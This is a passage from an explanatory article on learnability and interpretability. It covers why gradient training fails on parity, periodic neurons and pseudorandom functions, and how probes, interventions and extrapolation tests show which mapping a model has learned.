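Here x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution, w is a hidden list of d weights whose squares add up to 1, and ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted sum. The frequency γ sets how rapidly the output oscillates. A learner sees examples of x with outputs that contain small errors, and only has to predict a little better than the best constant guess. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of moderate width can approximate the function well, so the task isn't hard because of a limit on what the network can express.

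| Largest error in an output | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Learning is impossible, because the errors can turn every output into 0 |
| A small constant | Roughly d log γ examples are enough, but the known method takes exponential time |
| 1/d^c, for a constant c | No polynomial-time algorithm succeeds if a standard cryptographic assumption holds and γ is at least 2√d |
| e^(−(d log d)³) or less | A polynomial-time algorithm finds w (up to its sign) from d + 1 examples |

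The cryptographic assumption concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even a quantum computer cannot quickly find two points in an arbitrary lattice that are nearly as close together as any two can be. Song and colleagues showed that a fast algorithm for learning noisy periodic neurons would provide a fast quantum algorithm for this problem. Their result applies to every fast learning algorithm, whereas earlier proofs covered only gradient descent and similar methods.

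A case with one input shows why tiny errors matter. Suppose the hidden weight, with the frequency included, is 2.3. At x = 1 the angle is 2.3 turns, but its cosine determines only the distance from a whole number of turns, which is 0.3. The weight could therefore be 0.3, 0.7, 1.3, 1.7, 2.3, 2.7 and so on. At x = 1.7 the angle is 3.91 turns, or 0.09 from a whole number. Of the candidates below 3, only 2.3 fits, but a weight of 1.7 comes close because it gives 2.89 turns, or 0.11 from a whole number. An error of 0.02 turns at x = 1.7 would make this wrong weight fit perfectly.

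With d inputs, each of the d + 1 examples has an unknown sign and an unknown number of whole turns, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with d. Song and colleagues turned the search into a lattice problem and solved it with the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm. LLL finds only roughly the shortest vectors in a lattice, but that is enough here if the data are precise enough to clearly distinguish every wrong combination from the right one. Solving a set of linear equations then gives w.

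For d = 10, the theorem's condition requires each output to be correct to about 17,600 binary digits, while a 64-bit float has 53 bits of precision. For d = 100, rounding to 64-bit floats produces errors of about 100⁻⁸, comparable to the noise in the table's third row. The hardness result describes what happens as d grows, so it doesn't settle any single case, but it suggests that ordinary rounding is a serious obstacle.

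The late digits of the data can make a hidden setting easy to recover, but only for an algorithm designed to use them. They don't help ordinary gradient methods, and the earlier hardness proofs hold for those methods even when the outputs are exact.

### Parity

The parity problem is similar, but its inputs are bits. Someone secretly chooses a subset of d input bits, and the output indicates whether the number of 1s in that subset is odd. For two bits, this is the exclusive-or.

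A small ReLU network can express any parity. If s is the number of 1s in a hidden subset of three bits, then

s − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each further bit in the subset needs one more unit.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to express every parity of d bits. The network's accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d grew. At around d = 30, it did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

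The examples contained enough information to identify the hidden subset. Each one gives a linear equation modulo 2. If the label is odd for 110 and 001 but even for 010, the subset must be the first and third bits. Slightly more than d random examples are usually enough, and a computer can solve the equations quickly.

The gradient hardly depends on which subset is the right one. For squared error, the target affects the gradient only through its correlation with the rate at which the network's output changes with each weight, where correlation means the average product of the two. Any two different parities agree on exactly half the inputs, so they are uncorrelated when outputs are written as +1 and −1. No function can correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another. The squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most G², the average squared size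 of the rates of change above. Averaged over the possible targets, the part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has a squared size of at most G²/2^d.

The typical size of this part is at most G/32,768 at d = 30 and about G/10¹⁵ at d = 100. When training estimates the gradient from a sample, random variation hides a signal this small unless the sample has roughly 2^d examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved the bound for any architecture with a differentiable output, so a wider or deeper network does not avoid it.

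This does not rule out that some form of gradient descent can learn parities. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the hidden subset from the gradients on a list of random inputs, because the gradient for a single example depends strongly on that example's label, even though the average gradient over all inputs carries almost no signal. They also showed that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from one or a few examples, can in principle learn anything that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn. This requires a specially designed network, just as the earlier example required a specially designed three-step schedule for α. A later result, cited in a 2026 paper on loss landscapes, shows that parities are still hard to learn when training uses moderate batch sizes and limited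 gradient precision.

### Easier versions of parity

Parity is much easier to learn when the hidden subset is small. Fifty bits have about 10¹⁵ subsets, but only 19,600 of them contain exactly three bits, so the same bound on the gradient allows a much larger signal.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that various networks learn parities of k bits out of n in about n^O(k) steps, where O(k) means at most a constant times k. On small problems, this is close to the theoretical minimum for methods that work from averages over the data. For a fixed k, the number of steps grows as a power of n, which may be practical when k is two or three but not when it is 50.

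The error stays flat for a long time and then falls abruptly. Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient has slightly larger components for the relevant bits and that training steadily amplifies them long before the error improves. This ruled out the explanation that training guesses at random until it finds the right subset. A flat error curve is therefore poor evidence that training has failed.

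Extra labels can also help. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each example consisted of k pictures of a sloping line, and the network had to predict whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. A network trained only on this final answer learned more slowly as k grew, until it made no visible progress in 20,000 steps. The same kind of network did well after 2,500 steps when it was also trained on the correct slope for each picture. Suitable weights existed in both cases, but the separate labels made the gradient informative about each part of the task.

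### Hard problems without bad valleys

Gradient descent on the one-number model gets stuck in the wrong local minimum. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a mapping that a network can express but not learn, even though gradient descent does not get stuck in this way.

In a tree tensor network, each node combines the outputs of the nodes below it, and its output is linear in each input separately, as a product is in its factors. These networks can represent any logical formula that uses each input once, including every parity. They can therefore represent some functions that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomially many steps, at least if it averages the gradient over all the data.

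Furman and colleagues proved that for any target such a network can express, its error surface has no bad valleys, meaning that from every setting that isn't optimal, some path leads to a lower error along which the error never rises. A local minimum is also a global minimum if its weights have the smallest norm of any weights that give the same output. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves this smallest-norm condition once it holds.

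They suggest that the difficulty comes from saddle points, where a downhill path exists but the gradient is far too small for training to follow it. For the parity of all n bits, one such point is the setting at which the network gives even odds for every input. Near it, moving a distance r can lower the error by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 32 bits the exponent is 17, so a move of 0.1 lowers the error by at most a constant times 10⁻¹⁷.

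The theorems assume squared error averaged over all inputs and a target that the network can express exactly. Furman and colleagues only conjecture that flat saddle points explain hard targets in general. But the proof shows that the absence of bad valleys does not guarantee that training will succeed.

### Pseudorandom functions

In the comments on *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman uses pseudorandom functions to show why even a better training method would not always find weights that exist. The parity example is not enough to show this, because ordinary algebra solves parity quickly.

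A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input and produces an output. Without the key, no fast test can distinguish its outputs from those of a function chosen at random. Such functions exist under standard cryptographic assumptions, and a large enough network can express one with the key written into its weights. But no polynomial-time training method can learn to predict the outputs, because that method would then be a fast test that distinguishes them from random ones. The AES cipher presents the same kind of obstacle.

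Furman contrasts this with an ideal Bayesian learner, which would need very little data. With a 256-bit key, a few hundred yes-or-no outputs would normally be enough to rule out every wrong key. But the learner would need an impossible amount of computation, since there are 2²⁵⁶ keys to consider. Furman infers that volume in parameter space can't fully explain what training finds, because the settings that contain the key have some volume but gradient descent will almost never reach them.

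The argument rests on unproved assumptions and doesn't apply to photographs or English text, which nobody designed to be unpredictable. If the assumptions hold, no general theorem can guarantee that some feasible training method will learn whatever a network of reasonable size can express.

### Two studies from 2026

*Differentiable Horn Programs* (Mejri, 2026) constructs exact weights for a kind of logical reasoning. A Horn program is a list of rules such as "if it rains, the road is wet" and "if the road is wet and it is freezing, the road is icy". A reasoner starts from some facts and applies the rules until nothing new follows. Mejri designed a differentiable operator, a smooth formula with adjustable weights that is applied repeatedly, and gave a recipe that turns any Horn program into weights for it. With these weights, the operator made no mistakes in 2,000 test cases on four programs,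 the largest with 648 rules.

When Mejri instead trained the operator by gradient descent, its weights ended far from the constructed ones. The need for precision can't be the main reason, because the most sensitive constructed weights are +10 or −10, and accuracy stayed perfect after Mejri added random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Boué's α, by contrast, has to be correct to the last digit.

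The result is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem, because a network's weights can be far from one particular solution and still compute the same mapping, or nearly the same one. Mejri reports, without giving figures, that accuracy on unfamiliar cases "can be substantial", and suggests that training spreads each rule over many weights. The study shows that a constructed solution is a poor guide to the trained weights, but it does not establish how well training finds the mapping.

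Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, measured success on the task itself. Their networks learned arithmetic modulo 97, with tasks such as a + b, 2a + 3b and ab. Each number enters the network as a point on a circle, written as a complex number, and each hidden unit raises a weighted sum of the two inputs to a fixed power k. For k = 2, a unit computes

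(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁²x₁² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂ + w₂²x₂².

Multiplying two points on the circle adds their angles, so the three terms correspond to 2a, a + b and 2b. Adding units changes only the coefficients of these terms. A network with k = 2 can therefore express a + b but not a + 2b, however wide it is. Among the sums tested, a network can express ma + nb if and only if m + n = k.

Kam and colleagues trained networks on 39 tasks, with five values of k and three random starting points for each, for a total of 585 runs. Expressibility predicted the outcome of all but one run. That run, on a + 5b with k = 6, succeeded after longer training with a limit on the size of the gradient.

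The agreement in 584 of 585 runs is not very surprising, because in 510 of them the network could not express the target and a theorem already ruled out a good fit. The other 75 runs are more informative, because nothing guaranteed that gradient descent would find the weights. Of these, 74 succeeded at the first attempt.

These networks are easy to train because, with k at most 6, every output is a combination of at most seven fixed, uncorrelated terms. In the bound that shows parity is hard to learn, the gradient's signal is divided among 2^d uncorrelated targets, but here it would be divided among only seven. Fitting the training examples also determines all the coefficients, so a network that fits them normally gets the remaining examples right too. Kam and colleagues found no memorization without generalization in any of the 585 runs.

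By contrast, an ordinary ReLU network fitted the training data on all 39 of the same tasks, but on some it generalized only thousands of steps later. Because this network could express all the tasks, expressibility no longer predicted much.

These cases suggest that whether training finds a good setting depends on how much information the gradient carries about the target. It carries more when there are only a few uncorrelated alternatives to the target, when the hidden subset is small, or when intermediate steps are labelled. For α, large parities and pseudorandom functions, ordinary gradients carry almost no information about which setting is right. Knowing that good weights exist is not enough to tell these cases apart.

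### When the learner has to be a program

Cryptographic arguments limit what training can do in a reasonable time. Computable learning theory is about what a program can learn with unlimited time.

In ordinary learning theory, a learner is any rule that turns examples into a prediction function, even if no program can carry the rule out. Every class of classifiers with finite VC dimension is learnable in this sense. *On Learnability with Computable Learners* (Agarwal et al., 2020) showed that some of these classes are not learnable if the learner must be a program that picks its answer from the class.

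A simplified example uses the halting problem. For every number i such that program i halts, let the class contain the function that outputs yes on i and no on every other number. No function in the class outputs yes on two numbers, so the VC dimension is 1. Suppose a learner is given many copies of the example i, labeled yes, and must choose a function from the class that does about as well as the best one. If program i halts, the learner has to choose the function that outputs yes on i. If program i never halts, every function in the class outputs no on i. Checking the chosen function's output on i would therefore show whether program i halts, which no program can determine in every case.

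A learner could avoid this problem by outputting a function from outside the class. In this example, it could output a function that returns yes for whichever number it saw, whether or not that program halts. Sterkenburg (2022) proved in *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* that this doesn't always work. For some classes of finite VC dimension, a program can list and evaluate every function in the class, but no computable learner succeeds, even if it may output any computable function.

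These results have little direct bearing on a trained network, because a network with fixed-width weights has finitely many settings, and a program with unlimited time could try them all. The obstacle for real models is time. The results do show that finite capacity and computable functions do not guarantee, even in principle, that a program can do the learning.

### When inability to express a mapping settles the question

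If a model provably cannot express a mapping, it cannot learn that mapping exactly. It may still learn a useful approximation if a mapping it can express is close enough to the target.

For the squares 1, 4 and 9 at x = 1, 2 and 3, the best straight line is y = 4x − 10/3, with an average squared error of 0.22. No training method can find a better line, but this one would be good enough for some purposes. The mismatch between model and target is much larger in Kam and colleagues' experiment. For multiplication modulo 97 with k = 6, more than 99.9% of the target's squared size lies outside what the network can express, so training accuracy never rises above chance.

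The proof also has to apply to the system that people actually train. When Kam and colleagues let the network learn its own representation of the numbers instead of placing them on a circle, it learned 38 of the 39 tasks at every value of k. It still failed on multiplication, and a separate argument shows that it must fail for any representation of the inputs. At k = 6, the network must miss more than 92% of the target's squared size.

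Limits on what transformers can compute also need care when applied to language models. The limits on transformers that answer at once no longer apply when a model writes out intermediate steps, and a theorem about inputs of unlimited length may be consistent with a model being right on every input that fits in its context window.

Failed training is much weaker evidence about what a model can express. At d = 30, the network of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had 300 hidden units, several times as many as it needed to express the parity it failed to learn.

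## What evidence shows which mapping a model has learned

A perfect fit to the training examples doesn't show whether a model has learned a general rule or a table of answers. Researchers can look inside the model for quantities that a rule would need, such as the carried 1 in an addition. But they have to supply a decoder to read those quantities, and a complex enough decoder can extract almost any quantity, even one the model doesn't use.

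For example, Boué's decoder reads the samples 101, 010 and 111 from the binary number 0.101010111. A decoder that first flips digits 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 would read the same samples from 0.000000000, but only because its list of digits to flip encodes them. The same method works for any number and any samples, so finding information in a trained model proves little unless something limits the decoder.

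### Probing and the data-processing inequality

A network's units produce numbers called activations for each input. The activations for an input, or for one word of it, are called its representation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a representation, without changing the network. If a probe can predict from a language model's activations whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, the model may have learned some grammar, but the probe's success doesn't prove it.

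Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned this conclusion. They measure what a representation R reveals about a property T by the mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the property, and H(T | R) is the number still needed by someone who knows R. The data-processing inequality states that, for any function c,

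I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)).

A network computes its representation from a sentence. This processing can lose information but can't add any, so the representation can't hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does.

If the language model BERT never gives two sentences exactly the same activations, one can in principle recover each sentence from its activations, so they hold exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text. The same is true of a network with random weights if it also keeps sentences distinct. This argument treats activations as exact real numbers, so even a difference in the thousandth digit counts, as it does for Boué's α.

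Pimentel and colleagues also estimated these quantities for eleven languages. In English, specifying a word's part of speech takes 3.61 bits on average. A probe given BERT's activations left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, while one given fastText vectors, which depend on the word but not its context, left 0.39 bits. BERT's advantage was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total.

In six of the languages, the estimated advantage was slightly negative. The true advantage can't be negative, because the activations also identify the word, but the probes had too little training data to extract all the information in the activations. BERT did better on grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, but its largest advantage was only 12%.

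Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available to estimate how much information a representation contains, because a weak probe underestimates it. But they conclude that research should focus on how easy the information is to extract, and they leave open how to measure that.

### Limiting the probe

An earlier proposal was to check how well the probe can memorize. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

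| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of its score by memorizing words. Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate, slightly less than on the first layer, but it was more selective, at 31.4 points.

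Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorizing words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe need not do it badly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports another difficulty. Its probe looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on random tags, but other tests in the paper suggested that it was selective. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, but each tag depends on the word's identity, which the representation encodes. A high score on the control task therefore need not come from the probe alone.

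Control tasks are still used. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them as a baseline for probing, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tags. Researchers have also adapted the controls to other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching, which copies activations into another run of the model, will succeed with a given internal state from the model's step-by-step reasoning.

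States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one. All 50 main probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, which position alone can't explain.

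Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. One version uses online coding, in which the probe predicts each label after training on the earlier ones. Encoding a label to which the probe gave probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits.

Suppose a probe has to learn 1,000 yes-or-no labels, half of them yes. With one representation, it predicts at chance for the first 50 labels, which take one bit each to encode, and then learns the pattern, after which each label takes 0.05 bits. The total is about 98 bits. With another representation, it needs 800 labels to learn the pattern, and the total is 810 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the property is much harder to extract from the second representation. The area under a loss curve, used to estimate epiplexity, measures something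 similar. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description-length probes to study how language models use context.

A third approach specifies the observer. Xu and colleagues' *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which has high mutual information with an opponent's plans but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. If V is the set of predictors available to an observer, the usable information in X about Y is

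I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss in bits that any predictor in V can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without X. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Let X be two random bits and Y their exclusive-or, and suppose V contains only predictors based on a weighted sum of their inputs. X determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of the two bits helps to predict Y, so the usable information is 0. A hidden unit that computes the exclusive-or has 1 bit of usable information about Y. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

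Two papers from 2026 build on this idea. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* compares representations by what a later model could extract from them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* also applies the idea to single examples, where the value is negative if the predictor would do better by ignoring the input.

Usable information addresses the decoder problem better than mutual information does because its definition specifies the decoder. But the rest of the network may not use information that an outside observer could decode. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change its activations.

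### Matching a network to an algorithm

In an interchange intervention, researchers run a network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from a second input, and see how the output changes. They then replace the value of an intermediate variable in a proposed algorithm, such as the carry in an addition, in the same way and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

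A variable is rarely stored in a single unit. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, and replace the values of one or more of these coordinates. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that the network's outputs after these replacements match the algorithm's as often as possible. The alignment map is thus a decoder fitted to the data.

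Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that unrestricted maps make a match almost meaningless. For any algorithm and any network that solves the same task, some alignment map produces a perfect match under these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
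- The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's variables in order.

Roughly, such a map is possible because the activations still identify the input, so the map can be arranged to make every replacement produce the output the algorithm would give. Like a lookup table, it doesn't need different inputs to share any pattern.

The theorem shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. In their task, a sentence names two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next name is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

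With a powerful nonlinear map, the match was perfect even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model didn't begin to learn the task until about step 3,000. With linear maps, the match improved roughly in line with the model's accuracy and became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

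Sutter and colleagues computed these scores on sentences they had not used to train the maps, but the same names could appear in both sets. The nonlinear map did badly when the test sentences used new names, so it had probably learned something about the particular names rather than a general variable for word order.

Philosophers had a similar debate about physical objects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces it to Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992, who argued that simple definitions of "running a program" are trivial. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If we can label these states freely, they can match the successive states of any program.

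David Chalmers answered that the object must have separate parts corresponding to the parts of the program's state. These parts must affect one another as the program requires, and would still have to do so if the state had been different. The labels on the rock fail this test because they describe only what did happen. Geiger and colleagues regard the 2025 theorem as a stronger triviality argument, because its maps give the right result even when someone intervenes.

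Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since someone can use the map to control the network's outputs. But they argue that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much. People usually want to predict what a system will do with untried inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help. On this view, the evidence has to come from the predictions that the match makes possible rather than from the match itself. The failure on new names supports this reply.

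### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting alignment maps to linear ones avoids the theorem, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations and make them look like one variable.

For example, let d be −1 when a sentence's subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine, and suppose the network never uses d to choose the verb. It uses s instead, making the verb plural when s is above 0.5. The subjects are all singular, so s is 0.

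We can also write the activations as their sum, d + s, and their difference, d − s. Both are −1 for the masculine sentence and 1 for the feminine sentence. If we copy only the sum from the feminine sentence into the masculine one, the sum becomes 1 and the difference stays −1. Converting back gives d = 0 and s = 1, and the verb becomes plural. The intervention suggests that the network makes verbs plural after feminine subjects, which it never does.

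Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this nonsensical rule in a real language model, Pythia-1b. They also tested a more plausible claim, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for the carried 1. For 27 + 64, the model normally answers 91. If an intervention replaces the carry with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the answer should become 81. Rotations, the usual linear maps, had failed to find such a variable, but the interventions worked well after a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates.

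But the two coordinates had the same structure as in the example with d and s. One direction separated sums that carry from sums that don't, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. When the researchers removed both directions from the layer, the model got 98.8% of the additions right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random directions left accuracy at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on the two directions, though it doesn't prove that they are unused, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

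An intervention is better evidence if researchers choose the kind of map beforehand, fit it on one set of inputs, and test it unchanged on inputs of a different kind. Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random weights is a useful control, since a high score would show that the map can produce one without anything the model learned. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, which found that variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer variants of a task correctly. If a model compares prices in dollars, a variant might use Turkish lira. A parasite feature could still pass some of these tests, so it also matters whether the model does worse at the task when the variable is removed.

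### What a model does with new data

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and look at how it extrapolates. If the model has learned the laws behind its original data, it should favor answers consistent with those laws. This test avoids having to choose a decoder for the activations.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

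For our own solar system, the model predicted forces poorly even though its training data included 1% of the true ones. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one sample's formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

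The model could therefore make its original predictions without a general law of force that it could apply to a new task. It may have learned separate shortcuts for different kinds of orbit. The test doesn't rule out that its activations contained information about force, because a different method of further training might have made better use of them.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move about 90% of the time. The researchers then trained these models on small datasets that gave each board position a random yes-or-no label. A model that had learned to track the board should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same position, and often different answers for sequences that lead to different positions.

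The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating equal positions alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different positions. A transformer with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained models tended to group together positions that allowed the same next moves. Such grouping is enough for choosing a legal move but not for tasks that depend on the whole board.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure with orbits came from choices about the model's inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random initial representation, so the model had to learn which intervals were neighbors. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training. They then varied how many earlier positions the model received.

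| Positions the model can see | How well a linear probe recovers the force (R²) | How well a linear probe recovers the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model with a short view learned something like Newton's method, which calculates the force at each moment, while the model with a long view learned something like Kepler's, which fits an ellipse and continues it. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they determine the planet's current position and approximate velocity. The long-view model predicted more accurately, so accuracy on the original task would not have shown which model had learned something closer to Newton's method.

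The evidence comes from linear probes, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 even from the model that supposedly doesn't use it. The other model's R² of 0.999 suggests that the two work differently, but the difference doesn't show what either one computes. Training both models further on forces, as Vafa and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

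### Lookup table or addition?

The most direct way to tell which of two mappings a model has learned is to find an input for which they give different outputs. Suppose a model was trained on examples to add two-digit numbers, and we know which of the 8,100 possible pairs were in its training data. It might have learned addition, or it might have stored a table and, for a missing pair, copy the answer for a neighboring one. It might also add each column correctly but without carrying.

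The table below gives the answers for three pairs that were not in the training data, assuming that the training data did include the neighbors of the first two pairs.

| Test input | Table that copies a neighbor | Addition without carrying | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 + 34 | 54 or 56 | 55 | 55 |
| 27 + 64 | 90 or 92 | 81 | 91 |
| 250 + 370 | 198 (from 99 + 99) | 520 | 620 |

The first input can't show whether the model carries, because the addition requires no carrying. The second input, 27 + 64, is a better test because each of the three mappings gives a different answer.

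An answer of 91 rules out the copying table and the rule without carrying, at least for this input, but it doesn't rule out every table. If the training data contained 64 + 27, a table that ignores order would also give 91, so both orders have to be left out of the data. A table that averages the answers for 27 + 63 and 27 + 65 would give 91 too. Averaging neighbors on opposite sides always gives the correct sum, so this table can be as accurate as addition wherever it has such neighbors.

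An answer of 90 would fit the copying table, but a model that usually adds correctly could also give it by mistake. The pattern of errors over many withheld pairs would be more informative. If the model were wrong only when a sum requires carrying, and always by exactly the missing 10, it would probably have learned the rule without carrying. Comparing performance on training and withheld examples also reveals grokking in modular addition.

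Failure on 250 + 370 would show that the model's mapping is not addition for numbers of every length. It wouldn't show that the model had stored two-digit sums in a table, because it could have learned a rule that works only for two-digit numbers. The model might also never have seen a third digit in training.

If the training data contain all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, no two-digit input can distinguish a complete table from addition, because both give the same answers on those inputs. This is the normal situation for a large language model, since its training text probably includes most two-digit sums. Interventions could still give evidence about how the model computes the answers.

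Longer numbers avoid this problem. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can store fewer than 4 × 10¹² bits, so it can't hold a table of all their sums. If it adds 1,000 randomly chosen pairs correctly, we can be 95% confident that it adds more than 99.7% of all the pairs correctly, which it couldn't do by looking up separately stored answers.

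Even then, the model might not have learned addition exactly. A rule that loses any carry that must pass through ten columns in a row would give a wrong answer for fewer than one random pair in a billion. To detect the error, someone has to choose numbers that trigger it, such as a number made of twenty 5s and one made of nineteen 4s followed by a 5. When these are added, the rightmost column produces a carry that must pass through all the others, and the correct answer is a 1 followed by twenty zeros.
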